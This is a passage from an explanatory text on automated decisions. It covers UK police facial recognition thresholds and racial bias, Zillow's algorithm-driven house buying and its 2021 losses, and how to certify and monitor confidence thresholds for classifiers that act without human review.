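Face-matching software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for another face to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a possible match. Two photographs of the same person can score low if one is blurred or taken from the side, so a lower threshold finds more true matches, but it also matches more pairs of strangers who look alike.

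Police use facial recognition in two ways. In live recognition, software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a database search, an officer submits a photograph of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and the software returns a ranked list of similar faces. British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. A false match affects a passer-by in live recognition, and in a database search it affects someone who was once in custody and resembles the person in the photograph.

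The rules require human review of both kinds of match before police act. When cameras flag a person, an officer decides whether to stop them. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the results of a database search are intelligence and not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence before acting.

An officer often checks a live match by stopping the person, so the check itself burdens that person. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers did not stop four of them, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. South West Londoner reported that after an earlier false match, officers held Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, for 30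 minutes, demanded fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

### Testing live recognition on volunteers

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace, the live facial recognition system used by the Met and South Wales Police. In summer 2022, 405 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, mingled with the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. They walked past the police cameras about 4,000 times (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

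NPL later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. None of the photographs showed a volunteer, so any match to a volunteer was false. NPL used a far larger watchlist than the police did to get enough false matches to compare groups. When false matches are rare, their number is roughly proportional to the length of the list, so NPL could scale the results down to shorter lists. To measure missed matches, NPL added the volunteers' own photographs and counted how often the software recognised them.

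| Threshold | Volunteers recognised when on the list | Passes with a false match | Asian volunteers falsely matched (of 98) | Black volunteers (of 111) | White volunteers (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, the software falsely matched 20% of the Black volunteers at least once, compared with 8% of the Asian and 2% of the White volunteers. At the highest threshold, it falsely matched nobody but missed 21% of the passes by people on the list, up from 6% at the lowest. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above, and the Met has used 0.64 throughout 2026.

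Mansfield classed the system as equitable at a threshold of 0.60 because the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant. With so few errors, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equal treatment. All six people falsely matched at 0.60 were Asian or Black, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If a false match were equally likely on every pass, that would happen about one time in 36. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it proves little by itself, but the same pattern appears at the lower thresholds.

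The absence of false matches in 4,000 passes at a threshold of 0.64 is compatible, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to 0.075%, or about one in 24,000 when scaled to a watchlist of 10,000. But this bound treats every pass as independent, and repeated passes by the same volunteer are not. At 0.62, for example, both false matches were of the same person. If each of the 405 volunteers counts only once, the bound rises to about one in 2,400.

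The share of volunteers recognised depended on the crowd as well as the threshold. On the busiest day, at a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old. The police often have only older photographs, and the software would probably miss more people with those.

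### One threshold, six error rates

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reused the volunteers' photographs to test the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, covers 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold returns candidates even when the right person is not in the database, and all of those candidates are wrong.

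The table shows the share of searches for people who were not in the database that returned at least one candidate above the threshold. The last column instead shows the share of searches that missed someone who was in the database, at a threshold of 0.90. No group had any false matches at that threshold.

| Person in the photograph | False matches at 0.70 | At 0.75 | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | Missed at 0.90 |
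|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| All | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% |

The software tends to give higher scores to photographs of two different Black women than to photographs of two different White men, so more of the women's pairs exceed any threshold. To hold false matches at about 3%, the police would need a threshold of 0.75 for White women, 0.80 for Asian women and between 0.80 and 0.85 for Black women. Separate thresholds would be hard to apply because an officer would have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from a photograph and then treat people differently because of it.

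A single strict threshold nearly eliminates the difference between groups in false matches but creates a difference in missed matches. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the overall miss rate from 1.0% to 8.1%. At 0.90, the software misses 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. These misses leave crimes unsolved, which mostly harms victims.

False-match rates are probably higher in real searches than in the test, because the Police National Database is about 100 times the size of the test database. If false matches rise in proportion to database size, as Mansfield assumed for live recognition, the 0.2% false-match rate at a threshold of 0.85 becomes roughly 20%. Black people probably make up a smaller share of the real database than of the test database, which would somewhat reduce false matches for Black suspects, since the software mostly confuses people of the same group.

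NPL also estimated who would be wrongly listed if the people in the search photographs matched national arrest figures by race and sex. Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of the false top candidates.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

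How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. NPL's results suggest that most were not. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 in its test removed nearly all the false matches and lowered the share of true matches found by only 2.4 percentage points. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. A true match can also score low when the image is a grainy still from a security camera, so the real loss was probably larger. The police could measure it by rerunning searches at both thresholds for solved cases, where they know the right person.

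The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office's summary states that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not known either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that forces had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

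### Few wanted people in a large crowd

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes the results of every live facial recognition deployment. The rows of its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. The cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts, of which the Met confirmed 17 as false. About half of the alerts led to an arrest.

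These figures give two error rates:

- Per face scanned, 17 in 4.65 million is about one false alert in 270,000. This is the risk to a person who walks past the camera and is not on the watchlist.
- Per alert, 17 in 2,880 is about one in 170, or 0.6%. This is the chance that an alert is wrong, which matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

The Met lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, the share of false alerts would be only 2.3%.

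As with the mole tool, the share of alerts that are wrong also depends on prevalence, here the share of passers-by on the watchlist. British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at London railway stations in 2026. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) that by September the total had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests. The false-alert rate per face was no worse than the Met's, even though the only alert by June was false.

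The following calculation shows why. It assumes a million faces, the Met's false-alert rate of one in 270,000, and the 79% recognition rate that NPL measured at the Met's threshold.

| People on the watchlist per million faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 608 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 82% |

The top row resembles the Met's deployments, which got about one correct alert for every 1,600 faces. The Met mostly uses its cameras in places it classes as crime hotspots, where people on its list of about 18,000 images are presumably more common. A force that used the Met's software and threshold to scan commuters could have the same rate of false alerts per face and still find that a third or more of its alerts were wrong.

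Official statements can confuse the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert with the share of alerts that are false. For the year to September 2025, BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Met's false-alert rate as 0.0003%, or ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts that year, so about 0.5% of alerts were false. Both figures are correct, but the first is more than a thousand times smaller.

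Eight of those ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met told the BBC that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40%, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about one time in 80. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if at least about half of the people scanned were Black. The watchlist, rather than the software, could also explain the imbalance. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

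Measuring how many wanted people walk past without an alert requires a test with volunteers, or something similar, because the deployment record doesn't include these misses.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The security video was dim and grainy, and the thief wore a cap and did not face the camera. The Michigan State Police searched a database with a still from the video, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detroit police then put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

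NPL's near-perfect search results are of little use for judging how accurate a search with a picture like that one would be, because its staff generally retook photographs that were out of focus or showed closed eyes. NPL warned that worse images might give worse results. Testing had the same gap in the United States. In *Written Statement of K Kinsey USCCR*, Kinsey told the US Commission on Civil Rights that police often search with grainy images and that no public tests covered the systems and photographs they use.

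The line-up added little evidence because it depended on the search. The software picks out people from a large database who look like the person in the picture, so a witness who compares one of them with the same picture will probably see the resemblance too, whether or not that person is guilty. Independent evidence, such as a phone record that puts the suspect near the shop, would not have this flaw.

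Williams sued, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, and Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before putting a suspect in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

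By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from Police National Database searches, according to the council's documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. That count depends on forces recognising and reporting their mistakes. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) mentions a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Big Brother Watch cites his case in calling for a halt until Parliament legislates.

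### The position in late 2026

The Home Office's main reply to the NPL results is that trained officers review every match. It also says the police have reissued their guidance and that it has asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. NPL did not test whether this review by officers removes the bias. The officers' task is hard because the software has already chosen the faces for their similarity. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

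The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* quotes the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, crediting the technology with more than 2,100 arrests and calling it highly accurate. The court found the Met's use lawful. The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, after a pilot in Croydon led to 173 arrests.

On 4 November 2026 the UK government promised a law specifically on police facial recognition. The plan, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), includes independent bias tests and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details*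 (2026).

The Home Office had expected replacement software for database searches to be in operation in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. The November announcement describes the software as "without bias". In its 2025 summary, the department made the narrower claim that forces can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. The software's fairness will therefore still depend on the threshold, and forces that want more leads will again have a reason to lower it.

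## Zillow's automated house buying and a changing market

When police facial recognition flags the wrong person, an officer can find out within minutes by stopping them. Zillow, the most visited property website in the United States, had to wait months to learn whether a computer had overvalued a house, and it kept buying houses in the meantime.

From 2018 to 2021, Zillow bought houses for cash through Zillow Offers, made light repairs and put them back on the market. It wanted to earn a small margin for giving sellers convenience, rather than speculate on rising prices. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) explained that this depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. It had tested its ability to do this with historical data and simulations. It aimed to keep its average result per house within 2% of breaking even.

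*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises how investors suing Zillow said the company priced houses. Zillow started with the Zestimate, its published estimate of a house's current value. A pricing expert adjusted that figure, and other models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.

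### What the published error left out

Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for houses listed for sale and 7.26% for unlisted ones. Half of the estimates in each group had larger errors.

The lower figure is weak evidence about Zillow's purchases. A listing supplies photographs and an asking price, which make the sale price easier to guess, but many people who sold to companies like Zillow never listed their houses. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied such sales between 2013 and 2018 in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* and found that these sellers were about 27 percentage points less likely to list than others.

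Even a median error of 7.26% could be harmless if the errors were independent. If they follow a bell curve, that median corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.8%. Over 3,000 houses, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the average would typically be off by only 0.2%, well within Zillow's target. But if the model values every house 5% too high because it forecasts further price rises, the average stays 5% too high however many houses Zillow buys. The median error doesn't show this bias because it ignores whether estimates are too high or too low. It also measures how accurately the model estimates a house's current value, while Zillow's profit depended on the price months later.

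Publishing the estimates may also have made them look more accurate than they were. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, a 2023 paper, models a market in which buyers and sellers rely on published estimates. In that model, sale prices move towards the estimates, so the measured error shrinks even if the algorithm has no new information about the houses.

### From cash offers to closure

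In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer on some houses in more than 20 cities. Its press release, Zillow (2021), presented this as a sign of the estimate's growing reliability and quoted a median error of 1.9% for listed houses. Claims Journal (2021) reported that more than 500,000 properties were eligible. An inspector still visited after an owner accepted, but according to the investors, pricing experts no longer took part in the initial offer.

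House prices were then rising faster than Zillow had forecast. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, later said that the company decided to speed up purchases after a good first quarter. It bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter, a record according to Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021). That was more than twice the first-quarter number (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). The houses it sold that quarter earned an average return of 5.76%, almost three times the upper limit of its target.

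The investors allege that managers still wanted more houses and started a programme called Project Ketchup to get them. Between about June and August, they say, managers added "overlays" to the prices produced by the algorithm and analysts, raising offers by 4% to 8% on average. Zillow publicly attributed the rise in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand. No court has ruled on whether the investors' account is true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027. In 2026 Zillow asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision that lets the investors sue as a group, as Real Estate News (2026) reported.

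House prices rose much more slowly in the second half of 2021. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). News broke on 17 October that it would make no new offers for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, but it was soon trying to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for $2.8 billion. Court papers filed by Zillow (2026) mention a 31 October analysts' report, which found that many of its houses were listed for less than it had paid.

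Zillow announced on 2 November that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to take ownership of.

This forecast was also wrong, but in the other direction. Resale prices were higher than expected, and Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) put the fourth-quarter write-down at only $93 million. Even so, the houses sold that quarter lost an average of $24,738 each before interest, or 6.19% of revenue. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax over the year.

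### The same house with a different future price

Suppose a house is worth $400,000 in July, and a model has learned from recent sales that prices rise by 1.5% a month. It predicts that the house will sell for about $425,000 in November. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house will sell for about $408,000, and the forecast will be 4% too high. This is concept shift, because the house's features are the same but their relation to its future price has changed. The model is likely to overestimate the future price of every house the company buys that month.

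Zillow was badly placed to notice such a change because a house bought in July might have no resale price until the autumn. In Aberdeen, by contrast, the AI's recall rate jumped soon after new software altered the mammograms. Most of the houses Zillow sold in early summer were ones it had bought months before, when its forecasts were too low, so its latest results looked excellent while its new purchases were becoming riskier.

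In June Zillow upgraded the Zestimate to react faster to market trends. The upgrade could improve an estimate of the price in June, but it couldn't predict what buyers would pay in November.

### Owners choose which errors Zillow pays for

A model can also lose money in a stable market if owners accept the offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. The model's errors are then worse on completed purchases than on all houses. Using the model to make offers creates this selection, so a test on past sales won't show it.

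Imagine 1,000 houses that would each resell for $400,000. The model overvalues half of them by 5% and undervalues the other half by 5%, so its average error is zero. The company offers $420,000 for the first 500 and $380,000 for the rest. Ignoring fees and repairs, its result depends on who accepts:

| Owners accepting $420,000 | Owners accepting $380,000 | Houses bought | Average loss per house |
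|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | $0 |
| 90% | 30% | 600 | $10,000 (2.5%) |
| 90% | 5% | 475 | $17,900 (4.5%) |

In the middle row, some owners accept a low offer because they need to move quickly. The company still overpays for 450 houses and underpays for only 150, which is enough to miss a target of 2%. The median error is 5% in every row, so the company could not use it to detect the problem.

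The company could lower every offer by $10,000 to cover the loss in the middle row, but this would also change who accepts. If 80% of owners who received the higher offer accepted it, and 10% of those who received the lower one did, the company would still lose about $5,600 per house.

This kind of selection affects real house buying. An owner knows about a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour that an algorithm may miss. Zhang, Lu and Gui point out in *iBuyer vs Agent* that companies making instant offers have to rely on information from the seller. Buchak and colleagues found that such companies earned their lowest returns on houses that were hard to price, and bought none from the hardest quarter. They made money overall partly because they paid about 3.6% less than other buyers did for comparable houses. Raising offers by 4% to 8% would have eliminated that discount.

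A hot market makes the selection worse, as the bottom row of the table shows. An owner who can find an ordinary buyer in a few weeks has little reason to accept a low offer for a quick sale. In June 2021, sellers typically found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market that fast, roughly 80% of the houses the buying company had judged good were actually of low quality. This figure comes from a model calibrated on earlier years, not from Zillow's purchases, but it suggests that Zillow was expanding when selection was strongest.

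*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) proposes another source of overpayment. A model trained on past sales learns from winning bids, which come from the buyers who valued each house most highly, so it estimates prices above what a typical buyer would pay. This probably matters less for a company that also resells to the highest bidder. The paper acknowledges that other explanations also fit Zillow's losses.

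A silent trial, in which Zillow calculated offers but never sent them, would not have shown that owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high, because no owner could respond. Zillow could have checked for this after launch by tracking the houses whose owners declined, since only about 10% of serious sellers accepted. If those houses later sold for more than Zillow had offered, while the ones it bought sold for less than forecast, owners were rejecting offers that were too low and accepting ones that were too high.

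### Was it the model or the managers?

Zillow blamed unpredictable prices. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the November call that the company had been unable to forecast home prices accurately "at different times in both directions". But investors are suing Zillow over what it told them about its pricing, so the company has a reason to prefer this explanation.

There is a good case that management choices mattered more. If the investors are right that managers added 4% to 8% to offers, these overlays were about as large as the 6.19% average loss in the fourth quarter. Rival companies faced the same market and, according to Buchak and colleagues, appear to have cut their purchases in late 2021. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) that Zillow had entered the market late, bought unusual houses that algorithms price poorly, and bid more than its own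 model predicted for standard ones.

However, the model's errors helped create the problem. According to the investors' amended complaint, published by their law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), managers overrode the model because it was pricing houses too low and Zillow was missing its purchase targets. The managers may well have been right in the spring that the prices were too low, but they were wrong to keep paying extra as price growth slowed. Paying extra also made the model's measured accuracy a poor guide to the purchases, because Zillow was no longer paying the prices the model produced.

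Renovation capacity seems to have been a smaller cause. The investors say that Zillow ordered less work and paid lower rates, and that contractors began refusing jobs. Unfinished houses piled up, which raised holding costs and left Zillow exposed to the market for longer than it had planned. Zillow gave limited capacity as the main reason for missing its third-quarter revenue forecast, but its write-down came from paying more for houses than it expected to sell them for. In the fourth quarter it completed 39% more renovations than in the third and sold houses faster than it had expected, but it lost a large amount on the average sale.

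The decision to expand so quickly therefore probably did more damage than the model's ordinary errors. But better management would not have made the forecasts safe to use at every scale. Barton thought Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but could not eliminate the risk of funding a business 10 or 20 times larger.

### A cap tied to resale errors

Zillow could have limited the model's authority by capping how many houses it bought before learning what earlier ones would sell for. For example, a rule might let the company buy more houses than in the previous quarter only if its latest resales had come within 2% of break-even on average.

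The second-quarter result of 5.76% would have failed that test. It was a profit, but it showed that prices had moved much further than Zillow had planned for. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said rising prices accounted for a good part of the profit. Under the rule, Zillow would have bought at most 3,805 houses in the third quarter instead of 9,680. If the other 5,875 each lost the fourth-quarter average, the cap would have saved about $145 million.

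A cap that responded only to losses would have let Zillow expand in July, because its latest results were good. The cap would also have to apply to offers, not just completed purchases. When Zillow announced the closure, it still had to complete purchases it had already agreed to, and it expected its inventory of houses to grow for the rest of the year.

Such a rule would have required Zillow to stop expanding when it was making the most money on each house, even though the company believed it needed a much larger business to be consistently profitable. It also wouldn't have corrected the prices of the houses Zillow bought. But resale results depend on the price actually paid, including anything managers add, so the cap would have slowed purchases whether the model or the managers caused the mispricing.

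## An experiment on letting a classifier act alone when confident

Selective prediction limits which cases a model may decide, whereas a cap on purchases would have limited how many houses Zillow's model could buy. The model gives each case a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the model's output takes effect without review. Otherwise, a person decides.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to read customers' messages, such as "my card hasn't arrived", and start the right procedure. The classifier acts alone only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. Coverage is the share of messages on which it acts alone, and precision is the share of those actions that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it raises precision only if the model tends to be right more often when it is more confident.

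### Certifying a threshold

The bank wants a precision of at least 90%. Its staff label 400 messages not used to build the model, and the bank tries three thresholds on them, starting with the strictest.

| Threshold | Messages the model acts on | Errors | Precision in the sample | Chance of so few errors if the true error rate were 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 98% | 0.2% | Pass |
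| 0.90 | 200 | 9 | 95.5% | 0.4% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 91% | 32% | Fail |

A threshold passes if the chance in the fifth column is at most 5%. For E errors in n actions and a highest acceptable error rate α, that chance is

P = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to E

With no errors, the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ, the expression behind the rule of three, and the bank would need 29 error-free actions to pass. The threshold of 0.80 fails although its precision in the sample was above 90%, because a model with a true precision of exactly 90% would do at least that well about a third of the time. The bank therefore uses a threshold of 0.90, which gives 50% coverage.

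If the bank tested many thresholds and picked the best-looking one, an unsafe threshold would be more likely to pass by chance. The bank instead fixes the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure. It can then certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### How much a certificate costs

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how often a limited number of labels can certify any threshold. If a model's true error rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, it needs 179 labelled actions for an 80% chance of passing. A bank that wants separate guarantees for 50 types of message needs 450 for each type, because each has to pass a stricter test to keep the overall risk of a false certificate at 5%. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, the bank needs 13,407 for each type, or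 about 670,000 in all. A model whose error rate is only slightly below the limit may be safe enough, but proving it can take more effort than reviewing its work.

Their main experiments used three public collections of short requests to banks and digital assistants. They trained two kinds of language model five times on each collection, making 30 models. For each model, they repeatedly divided the remaining requests into 20% for planning, 60% for certification and 20% to stand in for later use. They also tested four other systems:

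| System | Test cases | Right without a threshold | Coverage at 80% precision | Coverage at 90% precision | Coverage at 90% with a certificate for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software functions | 753 | 83% | 79% | 17% | 9% (4 groups) |
| Moderator blocking toxic comments | 8,000 | 89% | 100% | 97% | 85% (5 groups) |
| Classifier of skin lesions | 1,003 | 86% | 100% | 52% | 46% (7 groups) |
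| Film recommender | 8,000 | 76% | 65% | 32% | 4% (18 groups) |

The language model chose the right function 83% of the time but could act alone on only 17% of calls at 90% precision. More test cases might have raised the 17% figure, but only if the model's confidence separated its correct calls from its incorrect ones.

The moderator's result depends heavily on the share of comments that are toxic. The researchers drew its test cases from a pool that included every toxic comment but only a sample of the others, so 48.1% of the pool was toxic. On a website where 10% of comments are toxic, Bayes's rule implies that only about half of the same classifier's blocks would be correct without a confidence threshold, compared with 89% in the test.

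Separate certificates protect groups whose errors an average would hide, such as the patients with darker skin in the mole example. Merging groups makes certification easier, and Priye and colleagues developed a method for choosing which to merge. But the statistically best merger may combine unrelated groups. When the researchers allowed mergers only within the same subject area, average coverage on one collection fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. If the law or fairness requires separate guarantees for particular groups, the bank has to accept lower coverage or collect more labels.

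### When the mix of requests changed

The certificate covers only traffic like the certification sample. Priye and colleagues tested the effect of a change in traffic on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Some requests are out of scope, which means the assistant was not built to handle them, so acting on one is normally an error. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original evaluation pool. When the researchers raised that share to 30% and kept the old threshold, precision fell to 0.753, so about one action in four was wrong, compared with a target of at most one in ten.

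This can happen without any change in the model. Suppose a policy acts on every in-scope request, gets 97% of them right, and wrongly acts on two-thirds of out-of-scope requests. If 6.25% of requests are out of scope, its precision is about 93%. If 30% are out of scope, then for every 1,000 requests it gets 679 of the 700 in-scope ones right and wrongly acts on 200 of the 300 out-of-scope ones. It acts on 900 requests in total, so its precision is 679 out of 900, or about 75%.

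This is prevalence shift, and reweighting can correct for it by making the old labelled sample resemble the new traffic. Each old case gets a weight equal to the new share of its class divided by the old share. Out-of-scope requests get a weight of 0.30/0.0625, or 4.8, and the others get 0.70/0.9375, or about 0.75. Priye and colleagues achieved the same effect by randomly discarding cases. From 1,600 old requests, their method would keep all 100 out-of-scope ones and about 233 of the 1,500 others. The bank can then certify a new threshold on those 333. The old out-of-scope requests are still useful because, under pure prevalence shift, the new ones look like them.

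With exact weights, precision recovered to 0.935, but coverage was only 0.455. The new threshold has to exclude more out-of-scope requests, and discarding cases leaves fewer labels for certifying it. Even a perfect system would act on only 70% of this traffic and leave the rest to people, so the loss is less severe than it looks.

Calculating exact weights also requires knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests, which an operator usually has to estimate. When the researchers estimated the weights with another classifier, coverage was 0.687, but precision was 0.867, below the target. An operator relying on those estimates would have wrongly believed that the system met the target.

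Reweighting can also correct for covariate shift, with weights based on how common each kind of input is, rather than each class. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) develops certificates for this case. They require that P(y|x) has not changed and that no kind of input has become more common by more than a fixed factor. The second condition rules out inputs absent from the labelled data, because reweighting cannot make up for missing examples. The procedure can also refuse to issue a certificate, which is useful when there is too little evidence.

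Uncorrected covariate shift can make the confidence score misleading. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes tests that included cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the shifts became more severe, deferring low-confidence cases no longer left the model with the easy ones, and the model became "over-confidently wrong".

### When the right answers changed

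Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift when the inputs stay the same. Suppose the bank changes its rules so that customers who write "my card hasn't arrived" now need an identity check instead of a replacement card. Customers send the same messages as often as before, so the weight of each input, which is its new frequency divided by its old one, is 1. The reweighted sample is identical to the old sample, in which the right answer is still a replacement card.

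Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, a new threshold based on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage, to 0.517. When they changed 10%, no threshold passed in any run, because at least one confident answer in ten was now wrong and raising the confidence threshold could not remove those errors. The models then had no authority to act alone, which was the right outcome, but reaching it required fresh labels.

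### Why detection is slow

An operator who doesn't know the correct answers have changed has no reason to collect those fresh labels. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% conditional shift only 11.3% of the time. If each probe was one request, the monitor had about 100 labels. The shift would then have added at most two or three errors, and chance alone often produces that many.

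Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, derived a lower limit on detection time that shows how the number of labels depends on the size of the change. Let τ be the highest acceptable error rate and r the error rate after the change. A monitor needs roughly ln A / kl(r, τ) labels, where

kl(r, τ) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

and A sets how rare false alarms must be. The quantity kl(r, τ) measures how much evidence an average label gives that the error rate is r and not τ. With A at 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 requests is at most 1%. If the limit is 10%, the formula gives these figures for a monitor that always labels 5% of the model's actions:

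| Error rate after the change | Labels needed | Actions before detection | Errors above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 5,200 | 520 |
| 12.5% | 3,550 | 71,000 | 1,775 |

The smaller rise in the error rate causes more extra errors in total before the monitor detects it, because halving a small rise halves the extra errors per action but roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

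A monitor could label more requests once it detected signs of a higher error rate, but it would still have to wait for its next routine label to detect them. Cao proved that no rule based only on past labels can avoid this wait. If a monitor labels one request in 100 and the error rate rises just after a label, 99 requests can pass before it gets any new evidence.

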